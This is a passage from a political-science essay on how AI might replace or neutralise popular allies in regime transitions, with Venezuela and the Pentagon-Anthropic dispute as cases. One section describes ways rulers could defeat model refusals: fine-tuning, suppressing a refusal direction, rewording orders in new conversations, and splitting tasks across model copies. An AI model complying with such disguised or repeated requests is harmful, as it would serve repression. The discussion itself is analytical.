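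Rodríguez quickly gave foreign companies greater rights over Venezuela's oil, displaying the newly approved law on 29 January. Phenomenal World argues that the law lets the United States become the main seller of the oil and decide how much of the revenue returns to Venezuela and how that money is spent. The United States eased sanctions, and Rodríguez began inviting foreign investors.

She moved more slowly on politics. An amnesty law passed in February. By April the government had freed about 500 political prisoners but still held roughly as many, according to the Venezuelan rights group Foro Penal. Her brother Jorge, who chairs the National Assembly, said elections would come eventually but that it was too early to say when.

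### Is Rodríguez a softliner?

Observers disagree about why she has made concessions. Michigan Public's *A month after Maduro's fall, Venezuela is under the gun to reform* (2026) gives two explanations. Phil Gunson of the International Crisis Group sees "a very difficult balancing act" between Washington's demands and civilian and military supporters who do not want a political opening. Many of them believe they would go to prison if they lost power. James Story, a former American ambassador to Venezuela, thinks she is doing just enough to appear to comply while she waits for Washington to lose interest.

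Victor Mijares, a political scientist in Bogotá, told DW that the reforms seem meant to keep the interim government in power indefinitely. An American official has defended working with chavismo by citing Spain and Portugal, where parts of the old regime helped with the transition. So far, Rodríguez has done less toward a transition than Spain's Adolfo Suárez, who put a law for an elected parliament to a referendum within six months of taking office.

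By O'Donnell and Schmitter's definition, a softliner need only expect that the regime will have to face voters before long. Rodríguez has good reason to dread an election. In AtlasIntel's polls, her support rose from 8.7% in January to 17.7% in late November, but Machado's rose from 38.2% to 53.5% as undecided voters made up their minds. Another pollster, Meganalisis, put Rodríguez at 3.4% and Machado at 70.1% around the end of October. In November Rodríguez told The New Yorker that she had never wanted to take part in elections. Mann (2026) reports in *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open* that she answered "I don't know" when asked whether she would run.

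Rodríguez has behaved more like an insider preserving the regime than one trying to open it, though that could change if she gives up control of the courts and the electoral council. Freeing prisoners counts as liberalisation in Mainwaring's sense, and many softliners have wanted to go no further. But she made her main concessions under threat, and until late 2026 few of them endangered her hold on power.

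### Machado comes home

Machado returned on 25 October after ten months abroad. *Trump's Strategy for Venezuela's Political Transition* (Colon 2026) describes a caravan that travelled about 400 kilometres from Barquisimeto to Caracas, where thousands of supporters met her. Rodríguez called it a "show", but the government did not arrest Machado. Rubio said the government had promised weeks earlier to leave Machado alone, so the United States, the patron that kept Rodríguez in office, was also giving her main opponent some protection.

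By 29 October Rodríguez was promising elections, though she gave no date. la diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026) reports that she said the world would witness them and also promised several wage rises over the coming year. Her speech was broadcast just before Machado was due to hold a press conference. Some of this was probably already in preparation, but the timing suggests that a popular rival could still put pressure on her, even though no crowd had helped her into office.

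The day after Machado's return, an American official laid out a sequence for the transition, which La Prensa's *La ruta de Estados Unidos para Venezuela* (2026) summarises:

1. A new Supreme Court of 32 judges takes office by mid-December, so that the old court cannot annul an election.
2. A new electoral council follows, without the power to decide which parties and candidates may run.
3. Rodríguez declares the presidency permanently vacant, which starts a six-month period for holding an election, probably in 2027.

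The six months are puzzling because in January Janetsky and DeBre described a constitutional deadline of 30 days. La Verdad's *EE. UU. espera que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (2026) reports the official's claim that current Venezuelan law sets the longer period. Cabello had suggested in September that the vote might come in 2028.

The government has negotiated these changes with opposition figures from the National Assembly elected in 2015, led by Dinorah Figuera. Machado's party has not taken part, though she has said she is willing to meet Rodríguez. On 24 November state radio reported that both delegations had praised the nominations for the new court (De La Cruz, 2026, *Delegations of National Dialogue salute flawless development of nominations*). The committee had until 11 December to submit its candidates. The current assembly, led by Jorge Rodríguez, must then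 approve them, so his sister's allies can still decide how independent the court will be.

### Why delay can pay

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fair election would leave Rodríguez 6 points worse off because she would probably lose office. If she refuses, she gains 10 points if Washington loses interest and loses 20 if it punishes her. Refusing is then better for her than an election only if the chance of Washington losing interest is above 47%.

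Suppose she frees some prisoners, signs the oil law and joins the talks, and this lowers the punishment for putting off the vote from 20 to 8. Delay is then better whenever the chance of Washington losing interest is above 11%. This is Story's "do just enough" strategy, and it can make sense even for someone who expects American pressure to last. A believable promise that she and her colleagues would stay out of prison would make delay less attractive. If it reduced her loss from holding an election from 6 to 2, the threshold would rise from 11% to 33%.

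There were reasons to expect American attention to drift. In February CFR's *Trump's Venezuela Policy Isn't Any Clearer a Month After Maduro's Capture* described the administration as improvising. An earthquake in June delayed the process by about eight weeks. Story thought Rodríguez was waiting to see whether the American midterm elections would weaken Trump, but the nominations for the court were still going ahead three weeks after the 3 November vote.

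### What Washington could and could not give her

Washington gave Rodríguez protection by frightening Cabello and anyone else who might have moved against her. It gave her money by easing sanctions and letting oil sales resume, though Rubio has pointed out that the remaining sanctions and the licences for doing business still give him leverage. It recognised her only in part, since American officials negotiate with her as the head of government but do not regard her as democratically elected.

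Foreign patrons and business could not give Rodríguez votes. Mijares thinks a noticeable economic recovery might improve the ruling party's chances, in which case American money would indirectly buy some popularity, but Machado still leads by more than 35 points even in the poll more favorable to Rodríguez. Patrons and business also could not make Venezuelans accept low wages or unpopular reforms. Unions have already agreed to campaign together for better pay, and a patron in Washington cannot settle that dispute as Yeltsin settled the miners' strike.

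Any successor whose authority came only from American approval would have the same problem. Mijares sees a difficulty for investors too, because they want laws that will last and a transitional government can't easily promise what the next one will do. An oil company that signs a 20-year contract with Rodríguez has to wonder whether an elected president will honour it. The American official's stated aim is an election whose losers accept that it was fair. That would require Venezuelans who dislike the result to abide by it, as the Conservatives mostly did after de Klerk's referendum.

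Rodríguez also has to share her patron, the United States, with other Venezuelan factions. Phenomenal World argues that Washington has influence over her faction, Machado's and the centrists around Enrique Márquez, a former presidential candidate. If so, American officials could drop her without losing their position in the country. De Klerk's voters could also have abandoned him, but only at another election.

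### Businessmen in the bush

Business leaders can also back a faction, bringing some of the same advantages as a foreign government. In September 1985 Gavin Relly, the chairman of Anglo American, South Africa's largest company, took a small group of executives and editors to a game lodge in Zambia. They met Oliver Tambo, the president of the exiled African National Congress, and several of his colleagues. P. W. Botha, then South Africa's president, had condemned the trip.

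The businessmen had reason to worry. The government had declared a state of emergency in July, after months of unrest in black townships. Chase Manhattan, an American bank, then stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, and the rand collapsed. Relly's group wanted to know whether the ANC would nationalise the mines and banks. The ANC did not give up the idea, but the meeting was friendly and made talking to a banned movement look more respectable to other white South Africans.

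Owners can withhold investment, loans and jobs, and they can move money abroad. Most of these measures hurt more slowly than a strike, though the foreign banks' credit squeeze in 1985 worked quickly. Owners can also help a softliner directly, as Anglo American did in 1992 when it canvassed its employees for a yes vote in de Klerk's referendum.

Business owners are unreliable allies for anyone who wants democracy. They mainly need safe property, enforceable contracts and people who turn up for work. Anglo American had prospered under apartheid for decades, and in 1987, two years after the meeting in Zambia, it dismissed tens of thousands of black miners during a strike. An owner may support reform because unrest has become expensive, then lose interest once the unrest ends.

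Venezuela's main employers' association, Fedecámaras, helped lead a coup against Chávez in 2002, and its president ran the country for two days. According to Phenomenal World, Rodríguez later helped reconcile the old business class with the tycoons who had grown rich under chavismo. By 2021 she was a guest at the opening of the association's annual assembly. Despite the reconciliation, Maduro barred Machado from running in 2024 and afterwards jailed more than 2,000 activists.

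Oil companies may push harder. Raul Stolk, a former oil industry lawyer who runs the website Caracas Chronicles, expects them to demand honest courts and political peace. Those demands could help the opposition, since the courts have been one of the regime's main tools against it. But a government can give companies reliable contracts and still keep a rival off the ballot.

### When the patron supplies the software

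American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model in the operation against Maduro, but Rodríguez needed no AI of her own to take or keep power. Even before AI existed, an insider could do without popular allies if a strong enough foreign government wanted them in office. AI is therefore one of several substitutes for popular allies, though it may be available to more insiders, since few can count on a superpower.

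A foreign government or its companies can also provide the systems a ruler uses to watch and administer the population. Reuters reported in 2018 that the Chinese company ZTE was helping Venezuela build the database behind the "fatherland card", which Venezuelans used to get subsidised food and other benefits. The card gave the government a hold over poor families, but it did not win Maduro a majority in 2024. His foreign protectors could not stop the raid either, and 32 Cuban military and security personnel died in it.

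Such exports have grown more capable. Amnesty International reported in September 2025 that Pakistan had bought a national internet firewall from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, and a phone-tapping system that used German and Emirati technology and could monitor at least four million phones at a time. Leaked documents showed that Geedge also worked in Myanmar, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. In *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, Dergacheva (2026) considers the main danger of AI in authoritarian regimes to be the ability to suppress any protest.

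The United States exports other parts of the system. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote complete packages of American AI abroad, from chips to applications. That November his government approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. The UAE may keep its government AI on its own infrastructure, but it needs American permission to buy more of these chips.

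A ruler with imported surveillance would have less to fear from a crowd like Machado's, because police could find its organisers before it gathered. But the system could also make the ruler easier for the foreign patron to control. Rodríguez can delay partly because American officials struggle to check what happens inside her ministries. If an American company ran the prison records and the payroll, those officials might learn the same day that she had not freed someone or that money had gone to an armed gang. They could also threaten to have the system switched off. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used them to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls.

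She would also have fewer ways to resist such pressure. A leader with popular support can tell a patron that the public will not accept a demand, and can sometimes prove it by letting people march. She could no longer make that argument if she had used the patron's software to keep people off the streets.

Competition between suppliers limits this dependence. Pakistan's earlier firewall used equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company. When Sandvine pulled out in 2023, Geedge took over. But changing suppliers takes time, and a president whose police system stops working during an uprising may have only a few days.

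## Who controls the AI: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the United States government argued in two courts that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, could gain too much power over American military systems. The dispute was between an elected government and a company free to sue it, not between factions of a closed regime. But the lawsuits produced sworn evidence about who can change or stop the AI that a government uses, and authoritarian governments rarely publish such evidence.

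### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California says that the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025 and awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million that July. The terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

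That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either blacklist it as a supply-chain risk or use emergency production law to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to it.

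Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, while accepting that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

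Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the designation made under the narrower law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Michael insisted a week later that Anthropic was still a designated risk.

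On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority saw the dispute as a disagreement over a contract term, not retaliation for speech. They reasoned that the Pentagon had worked with Anthropic throughout 2024 and 2025 despite the company's advocacy of AI safety (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The full court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably take the case.

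### What a supplier can change

Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation, but Lin found that a Claude model does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and that Anthropic cannot shut it down, alter it or see what officials ask it. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions, which existed only in the contract. In a second declaration, a week after his first, Michael dropped the warning and discussed only the risk from new versions.

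The appeals court accepted that narrower concern. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product in a way that denies its function to the government, whatever their motive. Even a well-meaning supplier can therefore count as a security risk because of its influence over its own models. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deliberate, deceptive subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

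The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and even a company that promises to allow all lawful uses trains the next version of its model. The government answered that it trusted Anthropic less. Its lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A dictator would probably reason the same way about a supplier that had already refused once.

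A supplier can cut off access to a model at once if the model runs on the supplier's machines, but if the government has installed it on its own machines, the supplier may have to wait months for the next version before it can act. Masnick's *dario amodei*, a page of posts on the news site Techdirt, describes how Anthropic shut down access to two new models in June 2026 after the Trump administration placed export controls on them. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the order as a directive to halt foreign use.

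The Moscow coup of 1991 lasted three days. In that time, a company hosting a rented AI model could have shut it off to help either the plotters or Yeltsin, but the supplier of a model installed on the customer's own systems could have done nothing for either side.

### A few companies in place of a crowd

A faction that relies on outside AI replaces many human allies with a few corporate ones. Yeltsin had to keep tens of thousands of miners on his side, and some of them called him a traitor within weeks. A rival whose ministry ran on one company's models would have to satisfy only that company's managers. They would be easier to negotiate with than strike committees in three coalfields, but if they changed their minds, the rival could lose all the AI support at once.

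Companies are also easier to threaten. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns about them. Anthropic held out anyway, but one company's refusal does little to stop a buyer that has other suppliers. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, its competitor OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon.

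Anthropic could also turn to the courts, and Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures 17 days after the company sued. A company in Caracas or Tehran would be unlikely to get that protection. Hardliners there could order a local supplier to stop serving a softliner. A foreign supplier would still have to obey its own government, which may be backing someone else.

Many people who dislike dictators would also object to giving companies a veto over governments. Michael testified that Anthropic told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call for permission, in real time, if they needed an exception to one of its restrictions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions, but a commander would still have reason to dislike having to call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's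 business, but that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). So both sides accepted that the Pentagon and Anthropic could have stopped doing business with each other.

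Conscripts and company boards are both unelected, but conscripts are numerous and come from the population they may have to shoot at, and a single conscript can rarely stop an army. A company's board is small and answers mainly to its shareholders. It might refuse to help a coup, or might help whichever side offers the better contract.

### Rules written into the model

A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with the government to fix it. The episode was minor, but it shows that a model can refuse a government agency's requests without anyone at the company intervening, and that the company can then stop the refusals.

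Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Anthropic shares Forethought's worry that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a seizure of power has always needed. In the constitution, Anthropic therefore asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such a seizure, even if the request comes from Anthropic, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters.

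The constitution lists a few things Claude must never do, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge legitimacy for itself. Anthropic asks it to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process such as an election, whether courts and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it, so a military version may not have all the same rules.

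OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, contains less about coups. In the 2025 version, OpenAI ruled out using its models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. The document's most basic rules override instructions from the businesses and individuals who use the model, so a ministry that rents the model cannot cancel those rules just by telling it to ignore them.

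Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Putting human control first is a sensible protection against a runaway machine, but it doesn't settle which humans should have control, including during a coup, when a general may be giving the orders.

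Anthropic and OpenAI also want their models to accept shutdown. Claude may decline an order, but it should not sabotage the people overseeing it or try to stop them from retraining it. A ruler whom Claude refuses can therefore switch it off and look for a replacement. Officials also have a practical reason to dislike built-in refusals. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

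### Could a model do what a conscript does?

In some ways a model's refusal could be more effective than a conscript's. A model trained to refuse an order does not have to wait and see what others do, as Grachev and Gromov did in Moscow. It has no pension to lose and no family for the police to threaten. If every ministry used the same model, it could refuse them all within minutes, before hardliners had time to find more obedient staff.

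But a ruler can find out in advance whether a model will refuse. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, with prompts that imitate real work. A dictator's engineers could ask a model to draw up arrest lists before any crisis and reject the model if it refused. The Shah could not have tested his army this way without risking the mutiny he feared.

Engineers can also remove a model's tendency to refuse. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The following year Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter. They found that refusal depended on a single pattern in each model's internal activity, and that suppressing it made the models comply. Newer models may be harder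 to change, but a government running an open-weight model on its own computers can keep trying without a supplier there to object.

Even without retraining the model, a ruler's staff can reword an order it refuses and try again. Suppose a model refuses an illegal order 90% of the time and staff try 20 versions. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the model complies at least once is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With a 99% refusal rate, it is 18%. These figures are probably too high, because a model that firmly refuses one version of an order is likely to refuse the next. But staff can start each attempt in a new conversation, with no record of the earlier attempts, whereas a soldier remembers the first order and may warn others. A supplier hosting the model might notice the repeated attempts, but Anthropic could not see such attempts on the Pentagon's systems.

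The ruler can also hide an order's purpose by dividing the work among copies of the model. One copy could compile addresses, another could schedule buses and a third could assign prison cells, without any of them being told that the work is for arrests. Governments mislead soldiers too, but a soldier in the street can see the people he has been ordered to shoot.

A ruler needs only one capable model that obeys. If some of a government's models might refuse political work, it could use them for office work and give the political work to a model that would not refuse, much as Iran's rulers chose which forces to send against protesters.

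A model that refuses orders would also help a softliner less than a defecting officer does. When Major Evdokimov brought his tanks over to Yeltsin, other soldiers could see it. A model that follows Anthropic's constitution would decline to take part in a coup, but the rule against helping to seize power does not require it to stop others from attempting one. If its refusal appears only on a screen in the interior ministry, no garrison commander will learn of it unless an official leaks it.

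Built-in refusals would probably hinder hurried plotters more than an established ruler, because testing, retraining and switching models all take time. Hardliners who seized a softliner president's office overnight would have to work with whatever model they found there. The model would still have to decide whose orders were lawful. In August 1991 the Soviet coup plotters announced that Gorbachev was too ill to govern, while Yeltsin declared their orders a crime. A model that received only official messages might have accepted the plotters' claim. A model that could not tell who was right and refused to help either side would have hurt the plotters more than Yeltsin, because they had to organise an assault and he mainly needed it not to happen.

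## Comparing the cases

Popular allies gave factions six resources, and AI would affect some more than others. The table gives the main case for each resource and a judgement on whether AI could replace it for a rival faction or neutralise it for the dominant one.

| Resource | What it did | Could AI replace it for a rival? | Could AI neutralise it for the dominant faction? | Evidence in late 2026 |
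|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | South Africa, 1992: ended the argument that de Klerk had no mandate | No, though it can help win real votes | Partly, by making real support look fake | Strong on persuasion in experiments, weak on faked mandates |
| Strikes | Soviet Union, 1989–91: stopped coal, which helped Gorbachev and then Yeltsin | Only if the rival can halt the government's machines | Yes, where machines keep enough output going | Moderate: driverless mines and metro lines work, but nobody has beaten a national strike with them |
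| Protection for defectors | Manila, 1986: delayed the attack on the rebel camp until other officers changed sides | Only for a defector who keeps control of armed machines | Partly, by finding organisers early or killing leaders precisely | Moderate on surveillance, weak on force |
| Disobedience | Moscow, 1991: commanders stalled and the assault never began | Only with a saboteur's or supplier's help | Yes, if the machines are reliable | Weak: small drone crews in Ukraine, but no city under automated control |
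| Public signal | Leipzig, 1989: unexpectedly large marches pushed the Politburo to remove Honecker | Rarely, through a leak that every insider sees and believes | Yes, by stopping the crowd from gathering | Moderate: Chinese data from the 2010s |
| Threat of revolt | Britain, 1832: made reform look like the safer choice | Hardly, because the rival must also be able to end the threat | Yes, by making revolt less likely to succeed | Weak, mostly theory |

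In every row, AI comes closer to neutralising the resource than to replacing it.

### Doing a job and convincing an audience

Miners, clerks and soldiers can help a rival by refusing to do jobs the government needs done. Voters, marchers and potential rebels help mainly by leading other people to conclude, for example, that the public supports the rival or that refusing reform is dangerous. The crowd in Manila helped directly by blocking the road, and it also convinced officers that an attack would mean a massacre.

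Jobs should be easier to automate than popular support, because coal is just as useful when a machine digs it, while a general who learns that software wrote a petition can ignore it. The cases mostly support this. A driverless truck does most of what a driver did, but no AI system can yet give a politician a mandate that hardliners with access to police files would accept.

AI has improved fastest at desk work, however, while arresting people and guarding cells still require humans, so a refusal by clerks may lose its force well before a refusal by soldiers does. It is also much easier to destroy belief than to create it, and a faction that cannot fake a majority can still make people doubt a real one. Votes and public signals may therefore be hard to replace but fairly easy to damage.

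Automating a job also mostly helps the government that needs the work done, rather than a rival who gains when the work stops. This would have been the case in the Soviet coalfields.

### Who gets the systems first

If the dominant faction usually gets new systems first, neutralising should come before replacing. All six rows fit this pattern, but most of the judgements rest on the same assumption about who runs the ministries, so the rows are not independent confirmations.

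Softliners sometimes run the ministries themselves, as de Klerk, Gorbachev in 1989 and Grey all did. But with early access to the government's AI, de Klerk would still have faced a vote among whites, and Grey would still have had to fight the House of Lords.

Persuasion is another exception, because a rival can get a persuasive model without a ministry's help. The person who runs a monitoring system may also be the rival's ally, as Mielke was when he sent Krenz his secret report.

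Iran and Venezuela break the pattern differently, because AI was not decisive in either. They are examples of how popular allies can lose their leverage by older means. Iran's rulers withstood an enormous uprising by relying on loyal gunmen and a communications blackout. In Venezuela, Delcy Rodríguez took office with American backing instead of the support of a popular movement.

### How losing one resource can disable others

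Khatami had 20 million votes but no armed force to back him. Iran's protesters in January 2026 turned out in large numbers, but no defectors joined them. Enrile and Ramos had defectors and still needed a crowd to hold their camp. Yeltsin had an unusual combination of advantages in August 1991. His election gave officers a president to obey, the crowd made an assault look likely to be bloody, and television showed the whole country that he was still free.

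Even an army may want public support. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) describes how Zimbabwe's army tried to make President Robert Mugabe resign in 2017. When he refused, the army encouraged people to demonstrate against him and allowed protests that it would not previously have accepted. The army already had the guns, so it presumably wanted the protests to show that the public was on its side.

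Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival needs votes, a crowd and defectors, and has a 70% chance of getting each. If the three are independent, the chance of getting all of them is 34%. If surveillance cuts the chance of a crowd to 20%, the rival's overall chance falls to about 10%, even though the chances of getting votes and defectors haven't changed. But if any one of the three would be enough, the same cut lowers the rival's chance only from 97% to 93%. The cases look more like the first situation, in which the rival needs all three. The effect may be even worse in the actual cases, because officers are less likely to defect when they see an empty street.

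Crowds contribute to at least four of the six resources. They protect defectors, send public signals and make the threat of revolt believable. In Little and colleagues' model, they also make votes matter, because rulers respect election results for fear of protest. Monitoring that stopped people from gathering could therefore hurt softliners more than armed robots would, and it would probably need less new technology. But millions of people still protested in Iran despite its extensive digital surveillance.

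### How often crowds mattered

Are these cases typical? Haggard and Kaufman's *Democratization During the Third Wave* (2016) reports that mass mobilisation was important in more than half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008. The "third wave" is the spread of democracy that began in the mid-1970s.

*Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo, 2016) uses two existing lists of democratic transitions, which define democracy differently. It attributes 42 of the 79 transitions on one list (53%) and 36 of the 73 on the other (49%) to mass conflict over economic grievances. A conflict counted only if it threatened the rulers and either removed them or made repression so damaging to them that they gave concessions.

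This definition misses some crowds. Haggard and colleagues count a transition as mass-driven only if economic grievances played a significant part, so they class Czechoslovakia in 1989 and Serbia in 2000 as elite-led, although both had huge demonstrations. But they also note that foreign pressure may have been decisive in five of the 42 mass-driven cases, and removing those five lowers the share to 47%. The true share for crowds of every kind could well be higher than either estimate.

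They count South Africa's transition as mass-driven. The white referendum rescued de Klerk, but on this reading black South Africans, who could not vote in the referendum, had done much to force the government into the reform he was carrying out.

In 15 of the elite-led cases, rival members of the elite ousted the incumbents. In Paraguay, for example, General Andrés Rodríguez overthrew Alfredo Stroessner in February 1989 without the help of a crowd. Stroessner had ruled for more than 34 years. Rodríguez won a presidential election three months after the coup.

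Neither list can show how often mobilisation fails, because both contain only countries that became democratic and so would exclude Iran in 2026. Dahl and Gleditsch avoid this problem by looking at every country in every year from 1950 to 2019, whether or not anything changed. They track coup attempts and large nonviolent campaigns for a change of regime, and measure the results on a scale from −10 for full autocracy to 10 for full democracy.

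A successful coup without a popular campaign was followed by an estimated move of about 2 points towards autocracy over the next few years. Successful coups tended to lead towards democracy when a campaign accompanied them. A failed coup combined with a campaign was followed by a move of about 6 points towards democracy. Moscow in August 1991 had a failed coup and a mobilised public. Some of this pattern may exist because the regimes were already collapsing, since a government that faces both a coup and a mass campaign is probably in deep trouble for other reasons.

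Only 13% of coup attempts occurred in the same calendar year as a campaign, and about 40% within four years of one, so most plotters already act without a crowd in the streets. If AI made such coups easier, past cases suggest the winners would more often tighten the regime than open it.

### The case that elites matter more

O'Donnell and Schmitter thought transitions begin with divisions inside the regime. In his later essay *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, Schmitter recalls that change from below had seemed to be giving way to change from above, which rulers either imposed or negotiated with the opposition. He adds that the new democracies threatened property owners much less than many people had expected. Elites who expect to keep their wealth need less pressure to accept an election.

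Huntington's *How Countries Democratize* (1991) supports a similar view with a count of 35 countries that democratised or significantly liberalised between 1974 and 1990. Rulers took the lead in 16, government and opposition acted jointly in 11, the opposition took the lead in six, and foreign forces intervened in two. People remember mass protests better than the drafting of electoral laws, but the opposition-led group is fairly small. It includes the Philippines and East Germany, two of the most famous cases of people power.

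If popular allies decided half of all transitions and AI prevented half of those, there would be a quarter fewer transitions. If they decided only Huntington's six out of 35, preventing half of those would mean about 9% fewer. But the 11 joint cases also needed an opposition strong enough to bargain with. Adding them gives 17 out of 35, or 49%, almost the same as Haggard and colleagues' estimate.

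The match is partly a coincidence, because the two studies disagree about individual countries. Huntington puts Brazil, Peru, Bulgaria and Sudan in the group where rulers led, while Haggard and colleagues classify all four as mass-driven. Huntington acknowledges that people in and out of power both played a part almost everywhere, and that scholars disagreed over whether strikes in 1979 and 1980 had made Brazil's government lose control of its transition.

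Counting who led each transition also misses why they acted. Mainwaring agrees that a united regime would be very hard to open, but points out that some insiders come to favour reform mainly in response to people outside the regime. The political scientist Ruth Collier has argued that popular mobilisation helped split the elites even in Spain and Peru, two standard examples of negotiated transitions. If so, a government that used AI to prevent protest might never produce softliners.

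Rulers can also open a regime by accident. In *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman (2020) lists several theories in which elites choose democracy, including one in which a faction liberalises to win support against its rivals, but concludes that deliberate choice explains at most a third of democratisations since 1800. In the rest, rulers made mistakes, such as calling elections they went on to lose. AI that gave a dictator a more accurate picture of public opinion might prevent some of those mistakes, and so reduce the number of transitions even where crowds played little part.

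### Mobilisation and the survival of new democracies

Popular allies may also matter after the old regime has gone. In *Mass Mobilization and the Durability of New Democracies* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar studied 112 young democracies in 80 countries between 1960 and 2010. He found that the longer people had mobilised before the transition, the more likely the new democracy was to survive. Kadivar was testing Huntington's 1984 claim that mass movements had seldom if ever created lasting democracies, and his results contradicted it.

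Kadivar argues that a long unarmed struggle forces people to build organisations, which then supply the new government with leaders, connect it to the public and help to restrain it. A softliner who reached office with AI and no movement would have no such organisations, and neither would the citizens under the new government.

Not all mobilisation helps democracy. Aleman and Yang found, in global data from 1970 to 1999, that transitions depended mainly on opposition mobilisation, but that mass political conflict endangered a democracy once it existed. This is compatible with Kadivar's result, because he measured mobilisation before the transition. Pinckney's *From Dissent to Democracy?* (2018) covers the transition itself. Among transitions that began with nonviolent uprisings, democracy was more likely where people stayed mobilised until a new regime was in place, and less likely where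 political groups used all-or-nothing tactics.

Haggard and Kaufman think social media played a significant role in more recent transitions, but that over the longer run lasting organisations such as unions were pivotal in getting people to act together. Although a chatbot can help gather a crowd within days, automation may deprive softliners of these more lasting allies by closing the workplaces where people used to form unions.

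### AI in the hands of protesters

Citizens can use AI as well. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, introduce ten essays on technology and politics for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. They argue that AI has made repression cheaper and spread it to more countries. On the measure of digital repression they use, the average score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. But they also argue that digital tools make corruption harder to hide and help people organise.

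Their examples are Hungary, where exposing corruption and opening channels outside the state-controlled media helped voters remove a powerful government, and Nepal and Bangladesh, where young protesters forced leaders from office. These are important successes, but they are better evidence for smartphones and social media than for AI. Phones helped gather the crowd in Bangladesh, but it was the generals who decided in August 2024 not to fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the next day.

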